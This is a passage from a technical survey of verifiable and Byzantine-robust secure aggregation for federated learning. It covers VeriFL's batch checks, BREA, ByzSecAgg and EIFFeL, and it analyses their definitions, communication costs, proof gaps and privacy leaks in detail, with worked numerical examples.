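Hashing a long vector is slow, so clients check a batch of rounds together. Each client draws a random coefficient for every round, adds up the masked sums weighted by these coefficients, and hashes the result once. It compares this hash with the same combination of the published hashes. If the sums were unweighted, a server could add 1 to the sum in one round and subtract 1 in another, and the changes would cancel. With random coefficients, a batch that contains a false sum passes with probability at most 1/q, where q is the prime modulus of the updates. Guo takes q to be about 2^κ, so this probability is negligible.

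### One specification for integrity and privacy

Guo defines security through an *ideal functionality*, an imagined trusted party that does the whole job and reveals only what the definition permits. It works as follows:

1. **Submit.** In each round, clients send their updates to the trusted party. It records each one and tells the server and the adversary only which client has submitted.
2. **Ready.** The server names a set of at least t clients whose updates the trusted party has recorded. The trusted party adds up these updates and gives the sum to the adversary.
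3. **Deliver.** The adversary decides what each honest client in the set receives. If it delivers the correct sum, the trusted party sets that client's cheating flag for the round to 0. If the server is corrupt, the adversary may deliver a false sum, and the trusted party sets the flag to 1. If the adversary delivers nothing, the client aborts.
4. **Verify.** A client asks whether its results for the whole batch were correct. The trusted party answers "success" if all the client's flags are 0, and otherwise tells it to abort.
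5. **Abort.** The adversary may name any client at any time. The trusted party tells that client to abort and stops communicating with it.

A protocol *realises* this functionality if a simulator that interacts only with the trusted party can reproduce the adversary's view jointly with the honest clients' outputs. Privacy requires that the view reveal no more than the sum. Including the outputs adds integrity, because the trusted party never outputs a false sum, so the simulator could not reproduce a run in which honest clients accept one. PriRoAgg, a protocol for robust rules, defines the two requirements separately.

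The specification also limits this integrity. A client may train on a false sum for several rounds before verification exposes it. The adversary sees the true sum before deciding whether the honest clients get it. The server can also leave out any honest clients it chooses, as long as t clients remain. As Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2026) explain in *FOVA*, a protocol that tolerates dropouts has to accept such omissions because nobody can distinguish a client whose message the server ignored from one whose connection failed.

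### Extracting the corrupted clients' total

Corrupted clients must also submit inputs to the trusted party before it reveals the sum. The simulator submits for them, so it must work out, while their updates are still masked, which inputs they have in effect chosen. It does this using the commitments. In the proof, Guo treats the hash function behind them as a *random oracle*, which answers every new query with a fresh random string. A commitment is the oracle's answer to a query that contains the seed. The simulator runs the oracle and sees the adversary's queries, so it can look up the seed behind each commitment.

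Suppose the adversary controls the server and a third client. The simulator draws 7 and 9 at random and sends them for the honest clients, and the server publishes the masked sum 8. Since 7 + 9 is 5 modulo 11, the third client has contributed 3. If the masks derived from its seed and exponent total 10, its input is 3 − 10, or 4 modulo 11. The simulator submits 4 and learns the overall sum, say 5, so the honest inputs total 1. The simulator has not yet opened the honest clients' seeds, and the probability that the adversary has already queried the oracle on them is negligible. The simulator can therefore choose the oracle's answers for these seeds so that unmasking gives 5.

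When several clients are corrupted, the simulator recovers only the total of their inputs, which is enough because it can submit random values with the same total. If the masked sum does not match the hashes, the simulator submits random inputs and delivers the false result, and the trusted party flags it. In the remaining case, two honest clients receive different masked sums that both match the hashes, which would be a collision and so happens only with negligible probability.

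The commitments serve the protocol as well as the proof. Without them, corrupted clients could wait for the honest clients to reveal their seeds, add them up, and then choose seeds that biased the result in their favor.

A corrupted client can still publish a false hash that matches an error the server adds to the masked sum. The check then passes, and the extracted total includes the error, so under the definition the error counts as part of that client's input. When the server colludes with clients, verification therefore guarantees only that the sum contains the unaltered total of the honest clients in the set, and that the adversary fixed its own contribution before learning that total.

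### How many clients may be corrupt

*SoK* (Korneev and Ramon, 2024) classes the clients in the original VeriFL as semi-honest and its server as a "forger", which may falsify data but otherwise follows the protocol. Guo's theorem for the repaired version allows a malicious server that controls malicious clients, provided the number of malicious clients is less than both t and 2t − N, where N is the total number of clients. For N = 100 and t = 67, the limits are 67 and 34, so up to 33 clients may be malicious.

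Secret sharing requires fewer than t corrupted clients. The stricter limit prevents the server from giving clients conflicting lists of dropouts. If some clients believed that client 5 had survived, they would release shares of its self-mask seed, while clients who believed it had dropped out would release shares of its exponent. With enough shares of both, the server could read client 5's update. Each list needs t signatures, and an honest client signs only one list. Suppose there are 100 clients and t = 67. If 33 corrupted clients sign both lists, the server needs 34 honest signatures on each, or 68 in all, but there are only 67 honest clients. If 34 corrupted clients sign both, it needs 33 honest signatures on each, and the 66 honest clients are enough.

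With a higher threshold, the protocol tolerates more corrupt clients but fewer dropouts. With t = 80, up to 59 clients may be corrupt, but the protocol stops if more than 20 are missing. A malicious client can also stop the protocol at any threshold by publishing a commitment that it cannot open, since all honest clients then abort.

Even this level of security does not stop poisoned inputs or wrap-around, and Guo considers range proofs an inefficient remedy for wrap-around. The adversary can also still draw inferences about honest updates from the correct sum and the corrupted clients' inputs. However, with 33 of 100 clients corrupt and t = 67, the sum covers at least 34 honest updates.

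### Two designs from 2026

Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, call verifiable aggregation "comparatively mature", but their survey covers only zero-knowledge proofs and trusted hardware. Checks based on inner products have less overhead but weaker guarantees.

Liao, Li and Wang (2026), in *EIFL*, compared five protocols and found that verification took longest in VeriFL because it computes its hash on an elliptic curve. In their own protocol, the server first returns the masked sum. The clients hash it with an ordinary hash function and expand the result into a random vector V. Each client then sends the masked inner product of V and its update. After unmasking, the clients check that the total of these values equals the inner product of V and the announced sum. The server cannot know V before it chooses a sum, because V depends on that sum.

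According to one theorem, a simulator can reproduce the server's view without the sum, so even the sum stays hidden from the server. According to another, a false sum passes the check with negligible probability, but the proof has a gap. The check is a single equation modulo a number R, which about one false sum in R satisfies. The server has the true masked sum and can compute V for any false one, so it can test candidates before sending anything. With R = 11, it would need about eleven attempts. The server needs only one vector that passes, so the proof is wrong that it would have to search exponentially many. The bound therefore requires R to be exponentially large in the security parameter, a condition that the theorem omits.

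Liao and colleagues rely on the proof of Bonawitz and colleagues for the privacy of individual updates. That proof does not cover the inner products, whose masks come from the same seeds as the masks on the updates. If an implementation used the same generator output for both masks, the server could subtract one message from the other and obtain a linear equation in the coordinates of the client's update. VeriFL's leak also came from data that clients sent only for verification.

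Zhou uses two servers that do not collude with each other. Each client splits its update into two random-looking shares, one per server, and computes a tag. The tag is the inner product of the update and a secret vector that all the clients know but neither server does. The servers add up the shares and the tags, and the clients check the summed update against the summed tag. Zhou proves by simulation that neither server learns anything about the updates, and that a server can forge a result with probability at most 1/R, where R is the smaller of the moduli for updates and tags.

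The forgery bound assumes that no client colludes with either server. A single colluding client could give a server the secret vector, and the server could then add an error whose inner product with that vector is zero. Zhou therefore claims privacy but not integrity when a server colludes with clients, and does not consider malicious clients. Liao and colleagues likewise assume semi-honest clients that do not help the server. Both kinds of inner-product check are designed to be faster than verification in Guo's repaired protocol, but Guo's proof covers a malicious server together with 33 malicious clients out of 100.

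## BREA and ByzSecAgg: removing outliers from secret-shared updates

Guo's repaired protocol delivers a correct sum, but the sum still includes whatever the malicious clients submitted. To leave out a poisoned update, the server has to compare it with the others without seeing it. BREA (2020), which So and colleagues call "the first single-server Byzantine-resilient secure aggregation framework", makes this comparison on secret shares. The server learns how far apart the updates are, selects a group that lie close together, and receives only the sum of that group. *ByzSecAgg* (Jahani-Nezhad, Maddah-Ali and Caire, 2025) keeps this design but greatly reduces its communication.

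### Multi-Krum

Both protocols select clients with multi-Krum. Given N updates, of which up to A are malicious, the rule scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its N − A − 2 nearest neighbours and keeps the m updates with the lowest scores. The score leaves out the A + 1 farthest updates, so an honest update's score can exclude every malicious update. The simpler rule of summing all the distances lacks this protection, which is why two attackers could defeat it. A malicious update has at most A − 1 other malicious updates among its neighbours, so at least N − 2A − 1 honest updates count towards its score.

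Suppose six honest clients send 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and one attacker sends 30. With N = 7 and A = 1, each update's score is the sum of its squared distances to its four nearest neighbours. Update 3 scores 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 10, and so does 4. Updates 2 and 5 score 15, and 1 and 6 score 30. The attacker's update scores 24² + 25² + 26² + 27² = 2,606. For m = 2, the rule keeps 3 and 4, whose mean, 3.5, is also the mean of the honest updates. BREA selects clients one at a time and recalculates the scores after each choice using one fewer neighbour, which gives the same result here.

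An attacker who sent 4 instead of 30 would have a good chance of having the update selected. Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues acknowledge that several published attacks get past multi-Krum, but their assumptions exclude those attacks.

So and colleagues chose a distance-based rule because it avoids the inefficient secure comparisons that a median needs. Clients only subtract and multiply shares. The protocol is efficient because it reveals the resulting distances to the server, which compares them in plaintext.

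### From shares to a selected sum

One round of BREA has six steps:

1. **Quantise.** Each client rounds its update at random to multiples of 1/q and encodes it in a finite field with p elements.
2. **Share.** It shares every coordinate with all the clients through a random polynomial of degree T, and broadcasts Feldman commitments so that recipients can check their shares.
3. **Compare.** For every pair of updates, each client subtracts the two shares it holds, squares the differences, adds them up over the coordinates and sends the total to the server.
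4. **Decode.** The server treats these totals as points on a polynomial of degree 2T, corrects the false ones by Reed–Solomon decoding, and reads the squared distance from the constant term.
5. **Select.** It runs multi-Krum and announces the m selected clients. If the announced group is too small, honest clients may refuse to continue.
6. **Sum.** Each client adds up its shares of the selected updates, and the server decodes the total.

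Let p = 101 and T = 1, and suppose two clients secret-share the updates 3 and 6 using the lines 3 + 20θ and 6 + 13θ. The difference is −3 + 7θ, so clients 1, 2 and 3 hold the differences 4, 11 and 18. Their squares modulo 101 are 16, 20 and 21. The only polynomial of degree 2 through these three points has the constant term 3·16 − 3·20 + 21 = 9, which is the squared distance between 3 and 6.

### How many clients the protocol needs

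So and colleagues state three requirements. The protocol must withstand A malicious clients, keep each update private from the server and from any T colluding clients, and finish despite D dropouts. They prove that this is possible if

N ≥ 2A + 1 + max(m + 2, D + 2T).

The term D + 2T comes from decoding the distances, whose polynomial has degree 2T. The term m + 2 comes from multi-Krum, which needs enough honest updates around those it selects.

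In their main experiment, N = 40 and A = 12, so 2A + 1 = 25 and the maximum may be at most 15. This allows m = 13, the value they used, and requires D + 2T ≤ 15. With T = 7, also their value, the protocol can tolerate only one dropout. With T = 5 it can tolerate five, and with T = 3 it can tolerate nine. Protecting against one more colluding client therefore reduces the number of dropouts the protocol can tolerate by two.

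The bound does not account for multi-Krum having one fewer update to compare each time a client drops out before sharing its update. Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues allow for this by requiring N ≥ 2A + D + m + 3. With 40 clients, 12 of them malicious, a single early dropout lowers the largest allowed m from 13 to 12.

### Correct selection and convergence

The first guarantee in So and colleagues' theorem is that the protocol executes correctly and the trained model is resilient. The claim of correct execution is close to a cryptographic integrity statement. The commitments tie each client to one polynomial, and error correction removes false distances and sums. The server therefore obtains the result of multi-Krum on the updates that the clients shared, however their data are distributed.

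This holds only if no squared distance wraps around the modulus, which So and colleagues assume but BREA does not check. With p = 101, the attacker's true squared distances from the updates 1 to 6 are 841, 784, 729, 676, 625 and 576. After reduction and decoding they become 33, −24, 22, −31, 19 and −30. The four smallest add up to −66, which is lower than the honest updates' scores of 30, −18, 10, −25, 15 and −16, so BREA selects the attacker's update first. A larger p does not prevent this, because the attacker can send a larger number.

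The published experiments do not settle whether this happens in practice. The malicious clients sent uniformly random field vectors, with p = 2³² − 5, which violate the no-wrap-around condition and are among the easiest attacks to detect. So and colleagues trained an image classifier on handwritten digits and report that BREA with 12 attackers among 40 clients was about as accurate as ordinary averaging with none, while ordinary averaging under attack diverged. They report similar accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs, and on digits when 20 of 100 clients were attackers and each client held only two kinds of digit. But under BREA's decoding rule, about half of a random vector's distances would come out negative, which would favour the attackers, so they probably calculated distances on ordinary numbers in the experiments.

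The proof of the second claim, about learning, assumes that the honest clients' data all come from the same distribution, so that every honest update is an independent, unbiased estimate of the true gradient. If clients hold different kinds of data, an unusual honest update may be as far from the other updates as a poisoned one. The theory does not cover this case, as So and colleagues acknowledge, and their test with unevenly distributed digits is evidence only for that dataset and that attack.

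The theorem also concludes that the gradient converges to zero, which contradicts one of its own conditions. For every possible model, the norm of the true gradient must be at least η√d·σ′, where d is the number of coordinates, η depends on N and A, and σ′ measures the noise from sampling and rounding. The definition of σ′ always includes 1/(2q), the most that rounding can contribute. For N = 40 and A = 12, η is about 25.6. With a million coordinates and q = 1,024, the gradient's norm would have to stay above 12.5 everywhere, so it could never approach zero. The argument does support the weaker conclusion that, while the gradient is large compared with the noise, the selected updates point on average in roughly the right direction. Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues use the same condition and draw the same conclusion.

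### What the distances reveal

The distances fix the shape formed by the updates, and the selected sum fixes its position. In the example with seven clients, the server learns all the distances and the sum 3 + 4 = 7. Only two sets of updates fit: the true one and its mirror image around 3.5, in which the honest clients send 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 and the attacker sends −23. So in one dimension the server learns almost everything. With a million coordinates, the same shape can be rotated in a vast number of ways, and the server cannot tell from the distances which is right.

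Known updates help to fix the direction. Suppose the server knows two updates, a and b, because their owners collude with it. Subtracting their squared distances from an honest update x gives

‖x − a‖² − ‖x − b‖² = 2⟨b − a, x⟩ + ‖a‖² − ‖b‖².

The unknown term ‖x‖² cancels, leaving one linear equation in x. T colluding clients supply T known updates, and subtracting the first distance from each of the others gives T − 1 equations per round for every honest client. For instance, three colluders holding (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 2) can recover the two-coordinate update x = (3, 1). The squared distances are 10, 2 and 10. The first two give 8 = 8x₁ − 16, so x₁ = 3, and the first and third give 0 = 4x₂ − 4, so x₂ = 1.

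Hou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PriRoAgg*, object that pairwise distances could help a curious server reconstruct updates, and their own definition permits leaking only sums of statistics over all the clients. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2020), in *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning*, had earlier defended the same leakage in their two-server protocol as "marginal for high-dimensional neural networks". They argue that a distance does not reveal whether two updates differ slightly in every coordinate or greatly in one. This property also weakens multi-Krum, because an attacker can make a large change to one coordinate while staying within the normal distance between honest updates.

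The argument of He and colleagues is persuasive about reconstructing a whole update, because seven colluders obtain only six equations in a million unknowns. But the colluders can choose their updates so that each equation reveals one coordinate. If b equals a except that one encoded coordinate is larger by 1, the difference between the two squared distances is 2(x_k − a_k) − 1, which gives that coordinate of x exactly. In a keyboard model, a non-zero coordinate for a rare word can show that the client typed it. Seven colluders could check six such words for every honest client in each round. Their updates could look normal, and the attack would work even if multi-Krum did not select them.

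The distances may also reveal which clients have similar data, whatever the dimension. If each client holds only two kinds of digit, for example, clients with the same digits would tend to send updates that are closer together. If the server knew which digits one of these clients held, it could make a reasonable guess about the others.

So and colleagues assume that the server does not collude with clients, and clients alone never see the distances. The equations therefore do not contradict their theorem, but they show how much it depends on that assumption. An earlier version of *ByzSecAgg* (2023) aimed to protect updates from a server colluding with T clients. The published version omits this goal, and its theorem treats the server and the colluding clients separately. Both versions let the server learn the distances.

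### Product shares without re-randomisation

The server decodes a whole polynomial for each distance, although it needs only the constant term. Let T = 1, let Δ be the difference between two updates, and let ρ be the difference between the random slopes used to share them. The polynomial is

‖Δ‖² + 2⟨Δ, ρ⟩θ + ‖ρ‖²θ².

Like any product of sharings, the polynomial that encodes a pairwise distance in BREA is not a fresh random polynomial. Xia, Hofmeister and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Resilient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning Without Privacy Compromises*, and Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues identify its coefficients other than the constant term as a second leak.

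How much this leak matters depends on collusion. A server acting alone normally learns nothing more about the updates from the extra coefficients. Rotating all the updates about the mean of the selected group, and rotating the differences between the random slopes in the same way, leaves every coefficient unchanged. Since the slopes are uniformly random, the rotated updates would have produced the server's observations with the same probability as the real ones.

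A colluding client breaks this symmetry. It knows its own update and slope, and it holds a share of the honest client's update at its own point θ_c. It can therefore calculate the vector t = Δ + θ_cρ, where Δ now stands for the honest update minus its own. The server supplies ‖Δ‖² and ⟨Δ, ρ⟩, and together they obtain

⟨Δ, t⟩ = ‖Δ‖² + θ_c⟨Δ, ρ⟩.

Everything in this equation except Δ is known, so it is a linear equation in the honest update. The distance to one known update would not have given the colluders a linear equation. For larger T, the same method gives one equation for each pair of a colluder's share and a colluder's update, or T² in all. With T = 7, that is 49 equations in addition to the six from the distances.

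ByzSecAgg fixes this by re-randomising the products with noise polynomials. For each pair of updates, both owners share a noise polynomial whose coefficient is zero in the position that holds the distance. Recipients use commitments to check that this coefficient is zero, because a malicious client could otherwise change its own distances. The noise removes the T² equations, but the T − 1 equations remain because they come from the distances themselves.

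### Commitments to guessable numbers

BREA's commitments are a more serious weakness than either of these leaks. Each client publishes a separate power of a public base for every coordinate, so anyone can test a guess at a coordinate's value, as with VeriFL's hashes. The coordinates are encoded as small integers, and with q = 1,024, a coordinate between −0.5 and 0.5 has only 1,025 possible values. Any client can calculate these 1,025 powers once and look up every such coordinate of every other client's update, without colluding with anyone. The privacy proof by So and colleagues does not cover this attack, because it relies on the hardness of discrete logarithms and then considers only the shares.

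Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues changed the commitments mainly to make them shorter. A trusted authority picks a secret number β and publishes g, g^β, g^(β²) and so on. A client uses these values to commit to a whole vector (w₁, w₂, w₃, …) with the single value g^(w₁ + βw₂ + β²w₃ + …). For example, modulo 23 with g = 2 and β = 3, the vectors (4, 1) and (1, 2) both have the commitment 2⁷ = 13, because 4 + 3·1 = 1 + 3·2 = 7. Anyone who knows β can easily find such a pair, so the authority has to keep β secret or destroy it. Finding a pair without β would be as hard as finding β, since β can be computed from the two vectors.

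An attacker now has to guess a whole vector at once, which is usually impossible. But the commitment contains no randomness, and updates can be sparse. In the keyboard model, a part of the update that covers only words the user never typed consists of zeros, and its commitment is always 1. If only one of a part's 109,000 coordinates is non-zero, with 1,024 possible values, an attacker has to test about 110 million candidates, which an ordinary computer can do. Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues require only that nobody can work out the vector from its commitment, which is weaker than requiring that the commitment reveal nothing about it. Adding a random blinding term to each commitment, a standard technique, would prevent attackers from checking guesses this way in both protocols.

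### Ramp sharing and its cost

In BREA, every share is as long as the update, so a client sends as much data as N full updates. ByzSecAgg uses *ramp sharing*, which packs several secrets into one polynomial. A client cuts its update into K equal parts, uses them as the first K coefficients, and chooses the next T coefficients at random. Each share is then 1/K as long as the update. T shares still reveal nothing, K + T shares recover the whole update, and any number in between reveals partial information.

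Squaring such shares does not give the distance, because the squares of the parts end up in different coefficients. Each client therefore shares its update a second time with the parts in reverse order. Suppose K = 2 and two updates differ by (3, 2). With one random coefficient in each polynomial, the differences might be 3 + 2θ + 4θ² in the first sharing and 2 + 3θ + 5θ² in the second. Their product is

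6 + 13θ + 29θ² + 22θ³ + 20θ⁴.

The coefficient of θ is 3·3 + 2·2 = 13, the full squared distance. The constant term is 3·2 = 6. From these two values, the server can work out that the differences are 3 and 2, up to their order and a common sign. Ramp sharing therefore needs the noise polynomials even against a server that acts alone. The earlier version of ByzSecAgg added noise only for K > 1, so for K = 1 it still had BREA's second leak.

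The product has degree 2(K + T − 1), so decoding requires N ≥ 2A + D + 2K + 2T − 1. A larger K makes the shares shorter but leaves less room for attackers, colluders and dropouts. With 40 clients, A = 12, T = 7 and D = 1, only K = 1 is possible, and the shares are as long as in BREA. Large groups benefit most. Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues compare the two protocols for 1,000 clients with A = T = 100 and D = 200, which allows K = 200. For a model with 21.8 million parameters, their formulas and the definition of BREA's commitments give the following amounts per round:

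| | BREA | ByzSecAgg, K = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Field elements each client sends | 21.8 billion | 220 million |
| Field elements the server receives | 6.8 billion | 454 million |
| Group elements in one client's commitments | 2.2 billion | 998 |

These figures are calculated, and Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues report no running times or training experiments. Almost nine tenths of the data the server receives in ByzSecAgg is shares of the pairwise distances, because there are 499,500 pairs of clients.

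Counting field elements also understates the traffic, because the commitments require p to have at least 2κ bits, where κ is the security parameter. For κ = 128, each field element takes 32 bytes, so a client sends about 7 gigabytes per round. The unprotected update, at 4 bytes per parameter, would take 87 megabytes. ByzSecAgg thus multiplies a client's traffic by about 80, compared with the factor of 1.73 that Bonawitz and colleagues calculated for masking alone.

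## EIFFeL: summing only the updates that pass a public test

BREA reveals distances because multi-Krum evaluates each update by comparing it with the others. EIFFeL (Roy Chowdhury et al., 2022) tests each update on its own. The server publishes a *validation predicate*, a yes-or-no test Valid(u) that anyone can compute, and the protocol sums only the updates that pass. The simplest predicate is a norm bound, which accepts an update if its length is below a threshold. Others compare the update with one the server computed from its own data, or with the last change to the global model. The server sets the thresholds using a small, clean public dataset. Multi-Krum is not a test of a single update, so it does not fit this form, but PriRoAgg later extended the approach to such rules.

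### The definition

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues define *secure aggregation with verified inputs* by two conditions. Let C be the clients in a round, C_H the honest ones, and u_i the update of client i. For integrity, the output must satisfy

Pr[output = Σ u_i over the clients in C_Valid] ≥ 1 − negl(κ),

where C_H ⊆ C_Valid ⊆ C and Valid(u_i) = 1 for every client in C_Valid. The sum therefore contains every honest update and no invalid one. A malicious client that submits a valid update may be counted or left out.

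For privacy, there must be an efficient simulator SIM such that

REAL(u_H, Ω) ≈ SIM(U_H, C_H, Ω).

Here u_H stands for the honest clients' updates, U_H for their sum, and Ω for the algorithm that the malicious clients and the server run together. REAL is the view in an actual run.

As with masked sums, the simulator receives the honest sum instead of the protocol's output, because the adversary can compute the honest sum by subtracting its own clients' updates from that output. The simulator can also use the honest sum to produce the correct output however the malicious clients behave, by adding the updates of those that passed the test.

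The definition assumes that every honest update is valid. A client can run the public test on its own update, and Roy Chowdhury and colleagues argue that a client whose update would fail has no incentive to take part.

In this definition, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues treat the server as honest for integrity, but for privacy they allow it to deviate from the protocol in any way and collude with malicious clients. A dishonest server could exclude a valid update from an honest client, which the clients are supposed to notice, or accept an invalid update from a malicious client, which would defeat the server's own purpose of training a good model. That reasoning suits a company training a model for its own use, but it gives no assurance to clients who depend on the model and do not trust the company.

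### Proving a computation on shared data

The clients could evaluate Valid on secret shares by general multi-party computation, but each multiplication would normally need a round of messages. EIFFeL avoids this with *secret-shared non-interactive proofs*. The client that owns the update computes all the intermediate results itself and secret-shares them, and the other parties check every multiplication with one test. The technique comes from Prio, a statistics-collection system in which two or more servers do the checking.

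For example, a predicate might accept a number x only if it is 0, 1 or 2. These are exactly the values for which x(x − 1)(x − 2) = 0, so the circuit has two multiplication gates and outputs 0 for a valid input. For x = 2, gate 1 computes 2 × 1 = 2 and gate 2 computes 2 × 0 = 0.

The client encodes these values in three polynomials. At t = 1 and t = 2, f(t) is the left input of gate t, g(t) is its right input, and h(t) is its output. The client also picks f(0) and g(0) at random. If both are 4, then

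f = t² − 3t + 4, g = t² − 4t + 4, and h = f·g = t⁴ − 7t³ + 20t² − 28t + 16.

The client secret-shares x, f(0), g(0) and the coefficients of h. The other parties, called verifiers, can then calculate a share of every wire in the circuit without exchanging messages. They get their shares of the multiplication gates' outputs from h and compute the rest by addition and multiplication by constants. They interpolate their shares of f and g from the wire shares. They must still check that the output is 0 and that f·g equals h.

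Suppose a cheating client submits x = 3. The gates should give 3 × 2 = 6 and 6 × 1 = 6, but the client shares a false ĥ with ĥ(2) = 0. The verifiers' own f and g satisfy f(2)·g(2) = 6, so f·g and ĥ are different polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree 4 agree at no more than four points. The verifiers therefore pick a random field element r and test whether

λ = r·(f(r)·g(r) − ĥ(r))

is zero. With the factor r, the expression has degree 5 and at most five roots. The client could choose ĥ so that the roots are 0, 1, 4, 5 and 6. Modulo 101, it would then escape with probability 5/101, and r = 3 would expose it with λ = 9.

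The test contains one product of shared values, f(r) times r·g(r). The verifiers compute it with a *Beaver triple*, which consists of shares of two random numbers a and b and of their product c. To multiply y by z, they reveal d = y − a and e = z − b, which look random because a and b are. Then

yz = de + db + ea + c,

and each verifier can calculate its share of the right-hand side locally. In the honest example with r = 3, f(3) = 4 and 3·g(3) = 3. With the triple (7, 10, 70), the verifiers reveal d = −3 and e = −7 and obtain 21 − 30 − 49 + 70 = 12. Since 3·h(3) is also 12, λ = 0.

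The client being tested supplies the triple and could supply a false one. If c is wrong by some amount, λ shifts by the same amount, which the client fixed before anyone chose r. The test multiplies the error in ĥ by r, so a constant shift cannot cancel it for every r.

For a circuit with M multiplication gates over a field of size |F|, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues state that a false proof passes with probability at most (2M − 2)/|F|. In the appendix they derive (2M + 1)/|F|, and the cheater above, who has five chances with M = 2, shows that this larger figure is correct. The difference is unimportant for realistic circuits. With M = 4,000 and a 56-bit field, the stated bound is 7,998/2⁵⁶, or about 10⁻¹³. If ten malicious clients each made one attempt in each of 1,000 rounds, the probability that any of them succeeded would be about 10⁻⁹. Clients cannot improve their odds by testing proofs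 beforehand, because the server announces r after they have submitted.

### Four rounds

Prio's proofs are sound only if all the verifiers are honest. EIFFeL has one server, so the clients verify one another, and some of them may lie. To handle this, the protocol uses error correction and Shamir shares of degree m, where m is the maximum number of malicious clients. All parties can read from and write to a public bulletin board.

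1. **Announce.** Clients post public keys, and the server posts the predicate.
2. **Share.** Each client shares its update and its proof with all the others. It posts the shares in encrypted form, along with Feldman commitments, which Roy Chowdhury and colleagues call check strings.
3. **Verify.** Clients check their shares against the commitments and flag anyone who sent a bad one. The server removes the culprits and announces r. Each client then posts its shares of λ and of the output for every remaining client, and the server decodes them and removes those whose proofs fail.
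4. **Aggregate.** A client that the server has wrongly removed can raise a dispute by showing that the posted shares decode to a valid proof. If it succeeds, everyone aborts. Otherwise the clients add up their shares of the accepted updates, and the server decodes the sum.

The rules for flags must handle false accusations. Suppose at most m = 10 clients are malicious. If 11 or more clients flag the same client, at least one accuser is honest, so the server removes the accused. If 10 or fewer do, the accused client must publish each disputed share. If the share matches the commitments, the accuser must use it; otherwise the server removes the accused. A client that flags 11 or more others must have accused an honest one, so the server removes it too.

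### Why the sum is correct

The integrity proof has three parts, the first of which is that EIFFeL accepts every honest update. Only malicious clients flag an honest client, and they are too few to remove it. Any of its shares that they dispute match its commitments. Its proof then goes to the other n − 1 clients, of which at least n − m − 1 are honest and post correct shares. Error correction recovers λ and the output if m < ⌊(n − 1)/3⌋, and the update is then accepted because an honest proof always passes.

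For n = 100, this condition allows at most 32 malicious clients. The correct polynomial has degree 32 and passes through at least 67 of the 99 posted shares. Any other polynomial of that degree agrees with the correct one on at most 32 shares, so even if it also matches all 32 false shares, it passes through at most 64. With 33 malicious clients, both bounds would be 66 and the server could not tell which polynomial was correct.

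Every accepted update is valid, except with negligible probability. A malicious client that gave an honest client a bad share has either left the protocol or publicly replaced the share. All honest clients therefore hold points on the same polynomial, so the server decodes the true λ and output, and the bound of about 10⁻¹³ applies.

Either the sum contains all honest updates or the protocol aborts. Anyone can repeat the decoding from the bulletin board, so an honest client, unlike one with an invalid update, can prove that the server wrongly removed it. Clients that passed the test may still send false shares of the sum, but error correction removes those shares.

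The last part has a gap if the server is dishonest. The server publishes a list of removed clients before anyone posts shares of λ, and clients on that list never get a λ. The server could list all the honest clients but one. With m colluding clients, it would then hold the m + 1 shares it needs to read the remaining client's update. The flags are public, so clients could prevent this by recomputing the list, but the protocol does not include this step.

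As in BREA, squares can also wrap around the modulus, which would let a very long update pass as a short one. A norm check therefore has to limit each coordinate before summing the squares. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) includes this limit in its protocol for the same reason.

### Where the privacy proof breaks

The privacy proof is a hybrid argument like the one for masked sums. Its main step replaces each honest client's update with an arbitrary valid one. The m colluding clients cannot detect the change because they hold too few shares and the validity proof reveals only that the update is valid. In the last step, the simulator picks the honest clients' shares of the sum so that they decode to the correct total and agree with the shares the colluders already hold.

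This works for the shares but not for the check strings, which, like VeriFL's original hashes, contain no randomness. For a coordinate with value s, the client posts g^s, where g is now a public base. The product of the honest clients' powers must equal g raised to the sum of their values, but the simulator's arbitrary updates generally have a different sum. Once the protocol reveals the true sum, anyone can tell that the simulated view is false.

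In practice, this failure lets an attacker guess a coordinate and test the guess, as in BREA, against commitments that EIFFeL posts on a public board. With the 56-bit field used in the experiments, the attacker doesn't need to guess, because standard algorithms recover an exponent in about the square root of the number of possibilities, here 2²⁸ or about 270 million steps. A larger field would stop this recovery but not the guessing. Adding a random blinding term to each commitment would prevent both attacks and repair the simulation.

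One of the proposed optimisations causes another leak. If m < (n − 1)/4, clients can multiply their shares of f(r) and g(r) directly and skip the Beaver triple. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues list this as having no drawback, but the clients reveal the product without re-randomising it, so a server and m colluding clients can generally solve for f(r) and g(r) from the product's coefficients and their own shares. These values would be harmless if r were random, because f(0) and g(0) mask them, but the server chooses r. If gate 7 squares a coordinate and the server announces r = 7, then f(7) is that coordinate, and the server and colluding clients can learn it for every honest client at once. Clients should therefore reject any r from 1 to M.

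### Removing a bad update or stopping

A protocol that can detect an invalid update but not remove it has to abort, so a single malicious client can block training indefinitely. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues therefore made removal part of their definition. EIFFeL can remove invalid updates only if fewer than a third of the clients are malicious. If between a third and a half are malicious, it can only detect them.

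EIFFeL classifies RoFL as a protocol that only aborts, which is partly right. In RoFL, clients mask their updates inside commitments, and each attaches a zero-knowledge proof that its committed values are within the norm bound. According to Lycklama and colleagues, the server discards a client whose proof fails. But a malicious client can also use masks that do not cancel. The server detects this only in the total and cannot tell which client is responsible, so it aborts the round and tries again with other clients.

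In *Fault Tolerant and Malicious Secure Federated Learning*, Karakoç, Küpçü and Önen compare several single-server protocols. They list ACORN, another protocol with range checks, as secure against malicious clients only in its ACORN-robust variant. They also note that, against a malicious server, both ACORN and EIFFeL protect only the privacy of inputs.

EIFFeL treats a client that fails to post its shares of λ as malicious, even if the client is honest and lost its connection. Its definition has no category for honest dropouts, but Roy Chowdhury and colleagues say that extending EIFFeL to handle them is straightforward. Error correction does leave room for this. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, the server could decode λ even if 38 other shares were missing.

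### The experiments of 2022

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues ran EIFFeL on two Amazon machines, one in Ohio and one in Oregon. Updates had 1,000 coordinates, the predicate had about 4,000 gates, and 10 per cent of clients were malicious. They compared the time for one round with BREA's:

| Clients | EIFFeL, seconds per round | Speed-up over BREA |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.1 | 2.5× |
| 100 | 2.4 | 5.2× |
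| 150 | 4.3 | 7.8× |
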